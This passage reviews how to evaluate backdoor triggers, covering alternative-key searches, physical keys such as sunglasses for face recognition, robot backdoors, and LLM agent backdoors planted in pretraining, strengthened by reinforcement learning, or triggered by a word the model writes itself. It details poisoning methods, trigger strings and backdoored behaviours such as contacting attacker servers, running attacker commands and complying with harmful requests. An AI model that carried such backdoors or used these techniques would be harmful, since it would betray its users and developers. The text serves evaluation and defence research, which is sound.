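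Abad and colleagues fed a backdoored image classifier ordinary pictures and the same pictures with the key, and used the average difference between the two sets of internal representations as a "backdoor direction". For each new picture, they then adjusted the colour values over 200 small steps to raise the target class's score and push the representation in that direction. No value could change by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. Across 24 combinations of data, network and attack, these alternative triggers succeeded 63% to 100% of the time. On one network whose original key was a blended Hello Kitty picture, they worked better than the original (99.5% against 84%).

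These wrong keys are unusual, though, because the search that finds them needs full access to the model and produces a different pattern for each picture, so nobody could print one pattern and reuse it. Abad and colleagues also don't report running the search on clean models, so it's hard to say how much of its success comes from the backdoor.

In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns that work on many pictures at once, which are closer to a usable key. They wanted to test software that highlights the part of a picture responsible for a prediction. If nothing else works as a key, a backdoored model seems ideal for this, because the responsible part should be the key.

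Researchers planted a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of the training pictures, then ran 1,000 searches for trigger patterns from random starting points. They kept the patterns that were nearly as effective as the original and checked whether they covered roughly the same pixels. On CIFAR-10, only 42% did with one search method, 19% with a second and 10% with a third. The rest differed substantially from the square in position or size. On a collection of traffic signs, 83% to 90% covered roughly the same pixels, though the test required less overlap.

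Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, ran a similar search on language models with a backdoor that makes them answer harmful requests. The search starts from three exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. Most of the strings it found were gibberish. On a model whose original key was "cf", the string "Lighting derived!" worked 73% of the time, compared with 69% for "cf". Averaged over four attacks, the new strings' success rate was within three percentage points of the original keys' on each of five models.

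The close match is partly due to selection, since the search kept only strings that reached 90% of the original key's success on a set of 50 requests. The published rates come from 712 other requests, so selection doesn't fully explain the match.

The search adapts a technique for making unpoisoned chatbots answer harmful requests, so some of the strings it finds might work without any backdoor. Testing them on the clean model would show how many. There is some evidence that the strings do use the backdoor. When the researchers weakened about 0.1% of the neurons, chosen by their response to the strings, the average success of the *original* keys fell from 65% to 2.5%. The strings and the original keys probably rely on some of the same neurons, although weakening neurons that help a model ignore its safety training might stop both even if they worked in different ways.

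### Accidents and searches are different tests

A model can have a wrong-key rate of 0% even when a search for another input that opens the backdoor nearly always succeeds. Testing randomly chosen wrong keys estimates how often the backdoor opens by accident, not whether someone can find such an input deliberately.

For example, Abad and colleagues computed small changes to make one backdoored classifier give any wrong answer, and only 1% of the pictures ended up with the target label. When they computed changes of the same maximum size to reach the target label, 99% did.

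The same gap appears when people use hidden keys for protection. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, tested SudoLM, a method for training a language model to release restricted medical knowledge only to users with a secret key. Plain requests without the key succeeded 0.27% of the time, but requests using techniques to get around the model's refusals, such as writing the beginning of its answer, succeeded 45.73% of the time.

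The threat model determines which result matters. A stranger at the door has no access to the network's internals and can only try on glasses. If 1% of other glasses work, they would need to try about 70 pairs for an even chance of finding one. If anyone can download a language model, a rival attacker can run the full search on their own copy.

Evaluators who report a search should state what access they used, how many attempts they made and whether the results had to be real objects or readable text. They should also run the same search on clean models, as Raj and colleagues did with face accessories.

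### Near misses

Testing wrong keys that look nothing like the true key reveals little about what the model has learned. It's more informative to start with such a key and make it gradually more similar to the true key until the backdoor activates.

Li and Kim did this with Instructional Fingerprinting, a method for proving who owns a language model. The owner trains the model to produce an identifying phrase, the fingerprint, when a prompt contains a secret string in a particular layout.

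| What the prompt contained | Prompts tested | Fingerprint appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Only the marker that starts every text | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| That marker and the words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| A random secret in a similar layout | 112 | 50.9% |
| A random secret in the exact layout | 112 | 47.3% |
| A secret of similar meaning in a similar layout | 8 | 100% |
| A secret of similar meaning in the exact layout | 8 | 100% |

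The third and fourth kinds of prompt show that the trigger depends largely on the layout, because a random secret activates the backdoor about half the time. An evaluator who used only the first two kinds would conclude that almost nothing except the correct key activates it. The last two rows are based on eight prompts each, so the true rates could be as low as 69%.

Parts of the key are another kind of near miss. Li, Han and colleagues tested parts of their original keys on 50 harmful requests. In a Llama 2 model with the key "Discussing OpenAI", the full phrase worked 66% of the time, "OpenAI" alone 64%, and "AI" 42%. With the key "BadMagic", the full word worked 70% of the time and "gic" 32%.

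These results don't show that almost any piece of the key will work, because they don't include the top right cell of the two-by-two table. Training a model on harmful answers can weaken its refusals in general, so the poisoned model could answer 30% of harmful requests with no key. In that case, "gic" has no effect. A Qwen model with the same "BadMagic" key answered only 6% of requests with "gic", so its rate without a key is probably low, and its 26% rate with "Bad" looks like a partial response to the key.

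For the door camera, the evaluator could test the same sunglasses in another colour, the same frame with clear lenses and a different style of sunglasses from the same manufacturer. If the key is two objects together, such as sunglasses and a particular hat, the evaluator should also test each object alone. The evaluator should rank these wrong keys by similarity to the real key before seeing any results, and run them on the clean model too.

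### Training a backdoor to ignore wrong keys

Attackers can also use near misses, by adding them to the training data with their correct labels. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack called SOS that does this. Its key is a set of words that must all be present, and the attacker also trains the model on texts that contain all but one of the words and keep their original labels. Yang and colleagues, who devised SOS in 2021, proposed measuring a false-trigger rate for such incomplete keys.

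That rate is a different measure from the false-firing rate on ordinary traffic. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, keys of five ordinary words fired falsely on 0.1% of general queries, and longer keys also triggered the backdoor more reliably when all their words were present. But general queries will rarely contain four of the five words, so the low rate doesn't show that four words would fail to trigger the backdoor.

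In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained image classifiers to respond to a trigger pattern only on the picture it was made for. A second network generates a different pattern for each picture. For about a tenth of the training examples, they added a pattern made for a different picture and kept the correct label. They then tested the trained models with mismatched patterns, in what they call the cross-trigger test.

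| Pictures | Accuracy with no pattern | Accuracy with another picture's pattern | Attack success with the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.54% | 95.25% | 99.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 88.16% | 99.32% |
| Traffic signs | 99.27% | 96.80% | 99.84% |

The test measures accuracy rather than how often the target label appears, so it gives only an upper bound on the wrong-key rate. On CIFAR-10, at most about 12% of the pictures with a mismatched pattern could have been wrongly given the target label, and the model gets about 5% of pictures wrong anyway.

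This kind of backdoor also seems to resist searches for other keys better than some other attacks do. When Abad and colleagues searched for changes of at most 8 per colour value on CIFAR-10, they reached the target label 22% of the time with this attack and at least 97% of the time with three others. With changes of up to 32, the rate for this attack rose to 94%, so the training made other keys harder to find but didn't remove them.

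Exclusivity can reduce accuracy. Ya and colleagues trained a model by repeatedly searching for the most effective pattern that hardly overlapped the true key, then teaching the model to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, between 83% and 100% of the working patterns they could still find lay close to the original square. Clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 78.3%. With a larger square of 5 by 5 pixels, it was 87.8%. They accept the loss because they do not intend to deploy these models, but an attacker would struggle to hide a 13-point drop.

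Both methods require control over training, which an insider who only contributes photographs doesn't have. The insider could still add correctly labelled pictures of colleagues in other sunglasses, which would look innocent. Chen and colleagues added none, since all their poisoning samples carried the target label. Their clean data may have had the same effect, because each correctly labelled photograph of a celebrity in glasses trains the model not to identify the target by glasses alone. In a company whose training photographs contain hardly any glasses, other glasses could trigger the same backdoor much more often, so an evaluator should report how often objects like the key appear in the clean data.

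## Test physical objects as keys

Most results so far come from keys that software added to an image. When someone wears the sunglasses instead, the light and angle vary, a turned head hides one lens, hair covers the arms, and the glasses sit higher on some noses than others. Distance changes how much detail the camera records, and preprocessing then crops and resizes the face, which can remove more. DeepID receives images only 47 pixels wide. If the crop covers 18 cm, a frame 3 mm thick takes up less than one pixel.

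A photograph of a physical key also captures its surroundings. If the attacker takes every poisoning photograph in one room with one phone, the same lighting appears in all of them along with the glasses, and the model can learn the lighting instead. An evaluator who tests in the same room won't be able to tell which one the model learned.

### Five people and two pairs of glasses

For their physical test, Chen and colleagues chose a pair of black sunglasses and a pair of red-framed reading glasses. Five friends wore each pair and posed at five angles, which gave 50 unedited photographs.

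They then held out one person at a time and used the 20 photographs of the other four people wearing the same glasses as poisoning samples. They added between 0 and 180 edited images, made by blending the glasses onto faces from the video collection. They tested each model on the held-out person's five photographs, so the model had never seen the test face during training.

With the sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two people with 40 poisoning samples (20 photographs and 20 edited images). For the other three, it stayed below 100% even with 200. The backdoor was harder to plant with the reading glasses, but with 80 samples the attack reached at least 20% success for every wearer.

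Each of these rates comes from five photographs, so it can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, and the reported minimum of 20% means that one photograph worked. Chen and colleagues conclude that for every person, at least one angle triggers the backdoor, but one photograph can't show that the same angle would work again in different light or with the glasses slightly lower on the nose. They also observed that some extreme side views worked with little more than the side of the glasses visible, which is better evidence that the backdoor tolerates changes of angle.

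The digital tests were a poor guide to how the two networks would compare. The attack with pasted sunglasses needed more samples on VGG-Face than on DeepID. But one wearer of the real reading glasses reached 100% on VGG-Face with only the 20 photographs of other people, and did not reach it on DeepID even with 200 samples. Image size might be part of the reason, because VGG-Face receives images 224 pixels wide, which would make the same thin frame nearly four pixels thick. Its earlier training on other faces could also matter.

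The model could also have learned to link the look of photographs from the researchers' own camera with the target, because the only such photographs in the training set carry the target's name. All the clean training images are frames from online videos. This can't fully explain the results, which differ greatly between wearers and between the two pairs of glasses. Photographs of the same five people without glasses, taken in the same session, would have shown how much it contributed. Chen and colleagues report a wrong-key rate of 0% here too, but they don't describe the photographs they used to measure it.

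### Seven objects on ten people

Wenger and colleagues included the missing comparison by photographing ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects, indoors and outdoors. They collected 3,205 images, 535 of which showed no object. The model learned the volunteers' real names from most of the object-free photographs, so neither the camera nor the faces could serve as the key.

For each object, the researchers mislabelled enough photographs to make up 25% of the training set and retrained the last layers of three face-recognition networks. The table gives attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets, averaged over ten choices of target. The clean models scored 99% to 100%.

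| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
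| Clip-on earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers, except for the tape on DenseNet. But the stickers and tattoos lowered clean accuracy by up to ten points on two of the networks, and a developer might well investigate a system that misidentifies one face in ten. Only the sunglasses left clean accuracy almost unchanged on all three networks.

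The poisoning budget was also very large. With 80% of the object-free photographs in the training set, a 25% share is about 143 poisoning samples. The average target had about 43 clean photographs, so roughly three in four images labeled as the target were poisoning samples.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the earrings' failure to their position. The tattoos are about as small and worked well, so size can't be the reason. Digitally moving the earrings to the middle of the face raised attack success on VGG16 from 69% to 99%, and moving the sunglasses down to the neck lowered it from 99% to 81%. A face recogniser relies mostly on the centre of the face, so it has trouble learning a key at the edge. It seems to learn facial features from the poisoning photographs instead, and then misclassifies ordinary photographs as the target.

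This also explains how the earrings could reach 85% attack success on DenseNet while clean accuracy fell to 63%. Sunglasses at the neck reached 100% on the same network and would have seemed a perfect key to an evaluator who looked only at attack success, but clean accuracy fell to 82%.

Position isn't a reliable rule for other attacks. In Dao and colleagues' accessory tests, the hat did better than the headband, although they class only the headband as on the face.

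The main weakness of the seven-object test is that the same ten people appear in the poisoning samples and the test photographs. The test shows that the backdoor works on new photographs of these people, but not whether it works on new wearers. The researchers chose the poisoning samples at random, so both sets could contain very similar photographs of one person in one place.

A small extra test partly makes up for this. Wenger and colleagues filmed participants wearing the bandana in a new setting, with a different phone, and extracted the faces from the video. The attack succeeded 95% of the time, though the test included no new people.

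They also tested a weaker attacker, who controls the photographs of only ten of the 75 people and picks a target from the other 65. On VGG16, the sunglasses still reached 100% and the bandana 98%, while the dot stickers fell to 85% and the tape to 68%.

### Other objects that activate the backdoor

To measure accidental activation, Wenger and colleagues photographed people wearing 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these accessories activated the backdoor whose trigger was a bandana over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among those that activated it most often.

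The sunglasses did better, with an average of 20% across the 26 accessories. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses tested ever activated the backdoor.

They traced this to the clean data. Three of the ten volunteers wear eyeglasses, so the model had already learned that glasses alone don't identify anyone. When they removed those three people and trained new models on the remaining seven, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%. Removing people also shrinks the dataset, but that could hardly explain why the sunglasses went from almost never activating the backdoor to always activating it.

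The result makes it hard to call any object a specific key without reference to the training set. With one training set, almost no other pair of sunglasses could replace the chosen pair as the trigger, but with another, any other pair could.

When Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas to the training data, accidental activation of the bandana backdoor fell a lot, though not to zero.

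### Poison that doesn't show the object

In the attacks described so far, the poisoning samples visibly contain the trigger object and carry the wrong label. The clean-label attack of Dao and colleagues avoids both, because its poisoning samples are correctly labelled photographs of the target with faint noise added.

In the strongest version, the attacker first photographs the intended wearer with the object. A substitute model then shows how training would change the network's internal numbers if those photographs carried the target's name. Call the direction of that change g₁. The attacker adds the noise to some of the target's photographs and calculates the direction of change that they would cause, g₂. The attacker keeps adjusting the noise to minimise

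1 − cos(g₁, g₂),

which is zero when the two directions are the same. Training on the altered photographs then pushes the network roughly where the mislabelled ones would have pushed it.

Success depends heavily on the amount of noise. Dao and colleagues tried sunglasses on five pairs of wearer and target, with 10% of the target's photographs poisoned. Success ranged from 98% to 100% when the noise could change each colour value by up to 16 on a 0–255 scale, and from 0% to 98% when the limit was 8.

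Their face collection has 21,238 images of ten volunteers. It contains 3,344 ordinary photographs, 9,790 with one of the seven keys, and 8,104 with ten other objects, which they collected to measure unwanted activation. The photographs were taken over two months, in several kinds of weather and from many angles. The volunteers are much less varied, as all ten are Asian and between 20 and 25 years old, and nine are men.

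The key is meant to work for only one wearer, so the backdoor can misfire when that person wears a similar object or when someone else wears the real one.

| Key | Attack success | Intended wearer, similar object | Other people, real key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | 98.7% | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| Fake beard, others trained to keep their names | 98.7% | 49.7% | 3.9% |
| Sunglasses | 97.5% | 0.7% | 13.9% |
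| Sunglasses, others trained to keep their names | 97.5% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

The second and fourth rows show a version of the noise that is also meant to keep the model from identifying other people wearing the key as the target. It reduces activation by the wrong people but has almost no effect on activation by similar objects. To make this version, the attacker would need photographs of those other people wearing the key.

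The 0.7% for sunglasses is less impressive than it looks because the objects that Dao and colleagues count as similar to sunglasses include headbands, which occupy a similar part of the face. They say that they chose the similar objects subjectively and that the rates shouldn't be used to rank the keys. A test with fifteen other pairs of sunglasses, as in the Wenger test, would be much harder to pass.

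Dao and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by choosing a target who often wears glasses. They picked a target who wears black eyeglasses in most training photographs and a wearer who otherwise has nothing on their face. Without any poisoning, one network mistook the wearer in sunglasses for the target in 26% of 121 photographs, and another did so in 16%. Adding 12 unaltered, correctly labeled photographs of the target in sunglasses to the training data raised these rates to 75% and 55%.

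Objects may be weaker keys if they don't cover the face or whatever other part of the image the model relies on. When the key was a tennis ball next to a cat, the same method succeeded 10% to 36% of the time, depending on which of five animals was the target, even with the stronger noise.

### Can edited images replace photographs?

Taking thousands of photographs is slow, so edited images would be a useful substitute in the poisoning set, but the evidence that they work is mixed. Wenger and colleagues pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto their poisoning images and found that the real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. Chen and colleagues found that their faint edits worked only when the poisoning set also included some real photographs.

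For each of four pairs of people, Dao and colleagues computed the noise from pictures of the wearer in real sunglasses and, separately, from pictures with sunglasses pasted on. With real sunglasses, the attack succeeded at least 97.8% of the time for every pair. With pasted ones, the success rates were 98%, 69%, 66% and 0%. Depending on the pair, an evaluator who tested only one could have concluded either that editing makes no difference or that the attack needs real photographs.

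These results concern the attacker's poisoned training data. The test images should always show the real object as captured by a camera, since that is the situation a claim about physical keys describes.

### Objects as keys for robots and vehicles

A robot sees the key from many positions during one task, and the attacker usually wants a whole sequence of actions. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of new scenes. It targets vision-language models, which take both images and text, used to control simulated household robots. In one simulator the key is a kitchen knife. When the knife comes into view, the attacker wants the robot to drop its task, pick up the knife and put it on the sofa.

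The researchers trained the backdoor in six scenes with the knife in 16 places. They tested it on 100 new combinations of scene, knife position and task, although some of the scenes had appeared in training. The two models trained with their full method completed the attacker's task in 78% and 74% of cases. They also built five unusual scenes, including a bathroom, a garden and a supermarket, where the backdoor activated 92.3% of the time across 27 tasks. That figure counts robots that began the attacker's plan, so it isn't comparable with the completion rates.

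This simulator draws a labelled box around the knife, which makes the test easier than it sounds. A second simulator draws no such boxes, and attacks there that used a vase as the key had success rates of 59% and 81%. Vases of different appearance also activated the backdoor, so an attacker doesn't need to bring a particular vase, but the key is less secret.

After ordinary training on a mix of normal and backdoor examples, the robots carried out the backdoor behavior in 7% to 81% of scenes without the key object. Adding pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the object was present reduced this to zero. But testing with the key removed doesn't show whether a similar object would also activate the backdoor, such as scissors when the key is a knife.

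*FlipVLA* (2026) uses a better control for this. The attack changes individual bits in a stored robot model instead of poisoning its training data. The simulated tests compare scenes with the key, scenes with only a distractor object, and scenes with neither. With a red mug as the key, success at the ordinary task fell from 95% to 7.5%. In the other two kinds of scene, the success rate stayed within 0.75 percentage points of the original model's.

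Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* and found that real robots are less reliable. The key was a blue cup on the table, and the attacker wanted the arm to put the cup on a white plate, whatever its instructions. The training data had 200 normal demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks, and the attacker also controlled the training.

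| Scene | Trials | Did the instructed task | Did the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no cup | 80 | 50 | not measured |
| Backdoored model, no cup | 80 | 48 | not measured |
| Backdoored model, cup present | 80 | 8 | 46 |

Huang and colleagues report that the cup disrupted 90% of the tasks, but the backdoored robot failed 40% of them without any cup. The 46 completed placements (57.5%) are much better evidence of a backdoor. Some of these could still be mistakes, because one of the instructed tasks was to put a blue bowl on the same plate, and a clean robot might confuse the blue cup with the bowl. But the attack worked just as often on two tasks that didn't involve the plate, so confusion can't explain most of the placements. Running the clean robot with the cup on the table would have shown how often it makes this mistake.

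In simulation, the same kind of model completed the attacker's task about 80% of the time. The real arm's lower rate is probably due more to clumsy movement than to failure to recognise the cup, since the arm completed its ordinary tasks only 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues didn't test new surroundings or object arrangements, so the result applies only to the tabletop setup they tested.

A robot's key can also be part of the background. *FlowHijack* (2026) used an open drawer, a white bag and a person in a plaid shirt as keys for a real robot arm, and reports that the arm consistently failed when they were present. These keys need especially careful testing for accidental triggering, because they can appear by chance, for example when a visitor happens to wear a plaid shirt.

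Evidence for vehicles is older and more limited. Dao and colleagues cite the BadNets demonstration, in which a yellow square on a stop sign made a classifier label the sign as a speed limit. Zhan and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ni and colleagues that used a red balloon in a driving scene as the key, and argue that such keys vary less in appearance than objects around a household robot. A serious road test would need to vary distance, speed, weather and time of day.

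### A minimum design

For the door camera, a physical test should include at least the following:

- Twenty wearers who appear in none of the poisoning photographs. If the attack is meant for one wearer, the evaluator should photograph that person on new days and use the other 19 to check whether the key works for the wrong people.
- Two places that don't appear in the poisoning photographs, with different light and, if possible, a different camera of the same type.
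- Three copies of the sunglasses, bought separately, in case the model has learned a scratch or a bent arm.
- Ten other pairs of sunglasses, chosen before the test.

Everyone should also pose without glasses in each place, which makes 14 conditions (three copies, ten other pairs and a bare face). Five angles each gives 20 × 2 × 14 × 5 = 2,800 photographs, fewer than Wenger and colleagues took. The evaluator should run all 2,800 through both the poisoned model and a clean one.

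The sample size is still the number of people and objects, not 2,800. Suppose the 20 wearers are a random sample of the staff and all of them reach a success rate set in advance. The 95% lower bound on the share of staff who could use the key is then 86%. If none of the ten other pairs works, up to 26% of sunglasses could still open the door, so an evaluator who wants to claim that the key is specific should test more sunglasses before recruiting more people.

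## Test ordinary text as a key in language models and agents

A file path looks the same every time it appears, so an evaluator doesn't need to test it under different light, angles and distances, as they would a pair of sunglasses. They should instead vary the text around the key and the person who supplies it.

Hu and colleagues used a row of ten half-width full stops as a trigger. This is a *rare string*, which the attacker has to plant where the model will read it, for example on a web page. They also used file paths containing a company's name. These are *ordinary strings*, which the victim's own work can supply, so the attacker needs no access once the model is in use but can't control when the backdoor fires or for whom.

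Some text keys depend on meaning or context rather than a specific string. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes keys that depend on particular words from keys that depend on meaning, such as any question about a chosen topic. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article about coding models, adds dates, authors and the codebase a file comes from as possible keys.

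Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted keys of this kind in an 8-billion-parameter agent. The keys included a user in Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a request in French and a very formal writing style. With suitable training settings, the agent carried out the attacker's action about 100% of the time with the key and 0% without it. For the city and address keys, the researchers changed only one field in the agent's instructions, which isolates the key's effect.

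The 0% covers only inputs that lack the key. If the key is French, the backdoor fires for everyone who writes in French, and a company that receives 2% of its requests in French would see the behaviour in about 2% of all requests. An evaluation of an ordinary key therefore also needs to measure the share of normal traffic that contains it. Hu and colleagues meant their paths to identify machines at one company. But Anthropic's Python library installs into a folder called "anthropic" on any user's computer, so a backdoor that responds to every such path could fire for many outside developers.

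### A backdoor planted in pretraining

Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test of an ordinary string as a key so far, because they followed the backdoor from raw web text to a working agent. They trained models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. One type of poison stated the link between the key and the attacker's command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, and the other showed the behaviour in example conversations.

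All later training used clean data. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples of shell commands, general instructions and safe answers, then trained it on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, on 200 shell tasks. The study shows that the backdoor survives a realistic sequence of training stages, but it does not show whether the backdoor would survive the far larger amount of training a commercial developer would do.

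A language model wrote about 1,000 requests for each key, on topics and in styles that the poison did not use. The path requests used 982 paths that appear in no poisoned document. The agent answered each request 32 times, with random sampling. The table gives the results, averaged over three training runs, after the last training stage for the poison that states the link as a fact.

| Model size | Path, at least 1 success in 32 | Path, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
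|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The poison written as conversations did much worse. At 4 billion parameters, it reached 3.2% with the paths and 0.0% with the rare string, even with 32 attempts.

Larger models were more vulnerable on average, though the runs varied a lot. With the paths and 32 attempts, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24% to 84%, while those at 4 billion ranged from 88% to 97%. The trend is less certain for the rare string, because the ranges for all three sizes overlap or nearly do.

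Results also depend on when in training the evaluator tests the model. After pretraining, the three 4-billion-parameter models' scores on the paths ranged from 1% to 85%, because a pretrained model hasn't learned the format of a conversation. After fine-tuning, all three scored above 83%, and later stages changed little. An evaluator who tested only the pretrained models could have cleared one that later became a dangerous agent.

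The study also reports that the attack still works when the poison is only 0.0005% of the text. That result comes from a single run using the rare string, which succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 32 attempts. It does not show whether the paths work at that dose. The only low-dose test of the paths at 4 billion parameters used 250 documents and never succeeded.

### One success in 32 attempts

The headline figure of 92.7% is a Pass@32 rate. For each request, the evaluator draws 32 answers and counts a success if at least one contains the attacker's command. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single answer.

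Pass@32 alone leaves a wide range of possibilities for Pass@1. If every request had the same chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, then

1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927, so p ≈ 0.079.

A success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the headline Pass@32 figure. If some requests are easier than others, the average must be higher than 8%, because extra successes on an easy request don't raise Pass@32. The measured Pass@1 was 50.9%, with the three runs between 37% and 62%.

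Comparing the two measures also shows that success rates vary widely between requests. If every request had a 50.9% success rate, practically all of them would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but 7.3% never did. The variation is greater for the rare string, where a uniform 1.8% success rate would give a Pass@32 of 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes came from a few requests on which the backdoor fired about one time in six, and it never fired on most of the others.

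Hu and colleagues justify Pass@32 because a deployed agent encounters the key many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is sensible for an attack that runs code on the victim's machine. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) note that how often a backdoor in speech recognition needs to fire depends on the attacker's goal. One activation is enough if it adds an instruction that makes an agent transfer money, but an attacker who wants to reverse the meaning of what someone says gains a little from each altered sentence and wants the backdoor to fire every time.

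Pass@32 repeats the *same* request, but a real agent gets different ones. At the average success rate, the rare string would have about a 44% chance of working at least once across 32 different requests drawn at random from the test set, compared with a Pass@32 of 10.5%. The chance is higher because a new request might work where retrying the old one never would. Pass@32 may therefore underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who can wait.

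Pass@32 greatly overstates the success rate for an attacker who expects a particular machine to meet the path only once. The relevant figure for that attacker is 50.9%. Pass@32 also understates the difference between the two keys. The path's success rate is about 9 times the rare string's with 32 attempts and 28 times with one.

An attacker who poisons web text also can't choose the training run. For the rare string, Pass@1 ranged from 0.2% to 4.0% across runs, so the chance of at least one success in 32 different requests ranged from 6% to 73%.

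### The missing control

Success rates were nearly equal on unseen and seen paths, both at Pass@32 (92.0% and 92.2%) and on single attempts (48.7% and 47.8%). The Pass@32 rates are close to the ceiling, which could hide a difference, but the single-attempt rates are not. The model clearly didn't just memorise a list of paths.

The table lists the tests that would show what the model did learn, with Pass@32 rates after the last training stage.

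| Prompts | Poisoned models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Setup requests with an "anthropic" path (4 billion) | 92.7% | 0% |
| The same requests with another company's path | not reported | not reported |
| Shell tasks with the rare string (4 billion) | 10.5% | 0% |
| The same tasks with a harmless identifier instead (all sizes) | at most 1.0% | 0% |
| 300 ordinary command requests (all sizes) | 0% | 0% |

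Comparison with the clean models shows that the poison causes the behaviour. For the rare string, comparison with the harmless identifier shows that the key matters too. The paths have no such control, and the requests that contain them are unusual. One published example is a request to set up a group of servers from a path "using the remote setup script", which is already close to a request to download and run something. A poisoned model might behave the same way when the path contains any other company's name, or when it gets any request to run a remote script.

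In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a backdoor trained on one internet standard responded to nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues guarded against this in the rare-string test by rejecting any task about downloading or installing, because it might set off the backdoor without the key. The two keys were therefore tested on different kinds of request, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% can't be due to the key alone.

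The missing test takes little compute because it needs no new training. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) builds each clean prompt by removing the key from an attacked one, so the two differ only in the key. Deleting a path would leave many setup requests without a subject, so an evaluator could instead replace "anthropic" with the names of twenty other companies. They could also put the "anthropic" paths into requests that need no download, such as counting the lines in a file.

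False-firing rates need the same measure as success rates. The study's summary reports Pass@32 for prompts with the key, but for the trigger-free versions of the rare-string tasks it reports the share of single answers that fired, which is below 0.06%. Over 32 attempts, up to 1.0% of those trigger-free prompts fired at least once. That is the fair figure to compare with the 10.5% for prompts with the key, though it is still far lower.

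False firing also depends on which ordinary inputs the evaluator uses, so testing on a single collection can miss it. In the speech study, Krčo and colleagues used the voice of the actor Judi Dench as the key and tested it on recording sessions they had kept out of training. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, produced the attacker's text for 92% of her clips. On other people's speech, it did so for 0% of clips from a collection used in training, 0.2% from a second collection and 19% from a third.

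### Phrases that leak, and training that strengthens them

Common phrases vary as much in how well they work as keys as the glasses did. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) compared nine phrases that are common in the data used to train assistants but rare on the web. The backdoor makes the model send the user's question to a server that the attacker controls. The best phrases looked like exam instructions, such as "Answer Choices: (A)". The model contacted the server 94% to 95% of the time with these phrases and 0% to 18% of the time without them. Medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" failed as keys because the model also contacted the server on 28% to 29% of inputs that didn't contain them. A model with a backdoor trained without a key contacted the server on 32% of inputs.

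Later training on clean tasks can strengthen a backdoor, although evaluators usually ask only how much of it survives. Lai and colleagues started with models in which the backdoor hardly ever fired, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The attacker's server returned correct answers, so contacting it earned a higher reward, and the models learned to contact it more often.

With an exam instruction as the key, the rate of backdoor behavior on unfamiliar questions rose during reinforcement learning from about 1% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and from near zero to 73% in Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the key, the rate stayed at zero in Qwen3-8B and around 7% in Claude Haiku 4.5. Someone who tested either model before reinforcement learning would have concluded that the attack had failed.

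Reinforcement learning had little effect on Hu and colleagues' backdoor, probably because running the attacker's script didn't help their agent solve its tasks. Lai and colleagues' attack requires the model to have internet access during training and the server to stay online. A weaker dose of poison produced no amplification in the version without a key. Still, an evaluator who wants to rule out a backdoor should test the finished model and repeat the test whenever the developer trains it further.

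### When the model writes the key itself

In a conversation, the model reads its own earlier answers as well as the user's messages. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts the key in one of those answers. The user asks a harmless question, and the backdoored model happens to use the word "dormant" in its answer. The user then makes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, and it complies, even though neither of the user's messages contains the key.

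The training data contained pairs of conversations with the same question and the same harmful request. The model's first answer included the word "dormant" in only one conversation of each pair, and the model complied with the harmful request only in that conversation. In the test, the models wrote their own first answers, so the researchers had to measure both how often the word appeared and how often the model complied after it appeared.

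They report the second as the attack success rate. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, it ranged from 84% to 100% across four models. But over all the poisoning rates, the word appeared in only 22% to 65% of first answers. Gemma had the lowest figure, 22%, despite a 100% success rate.

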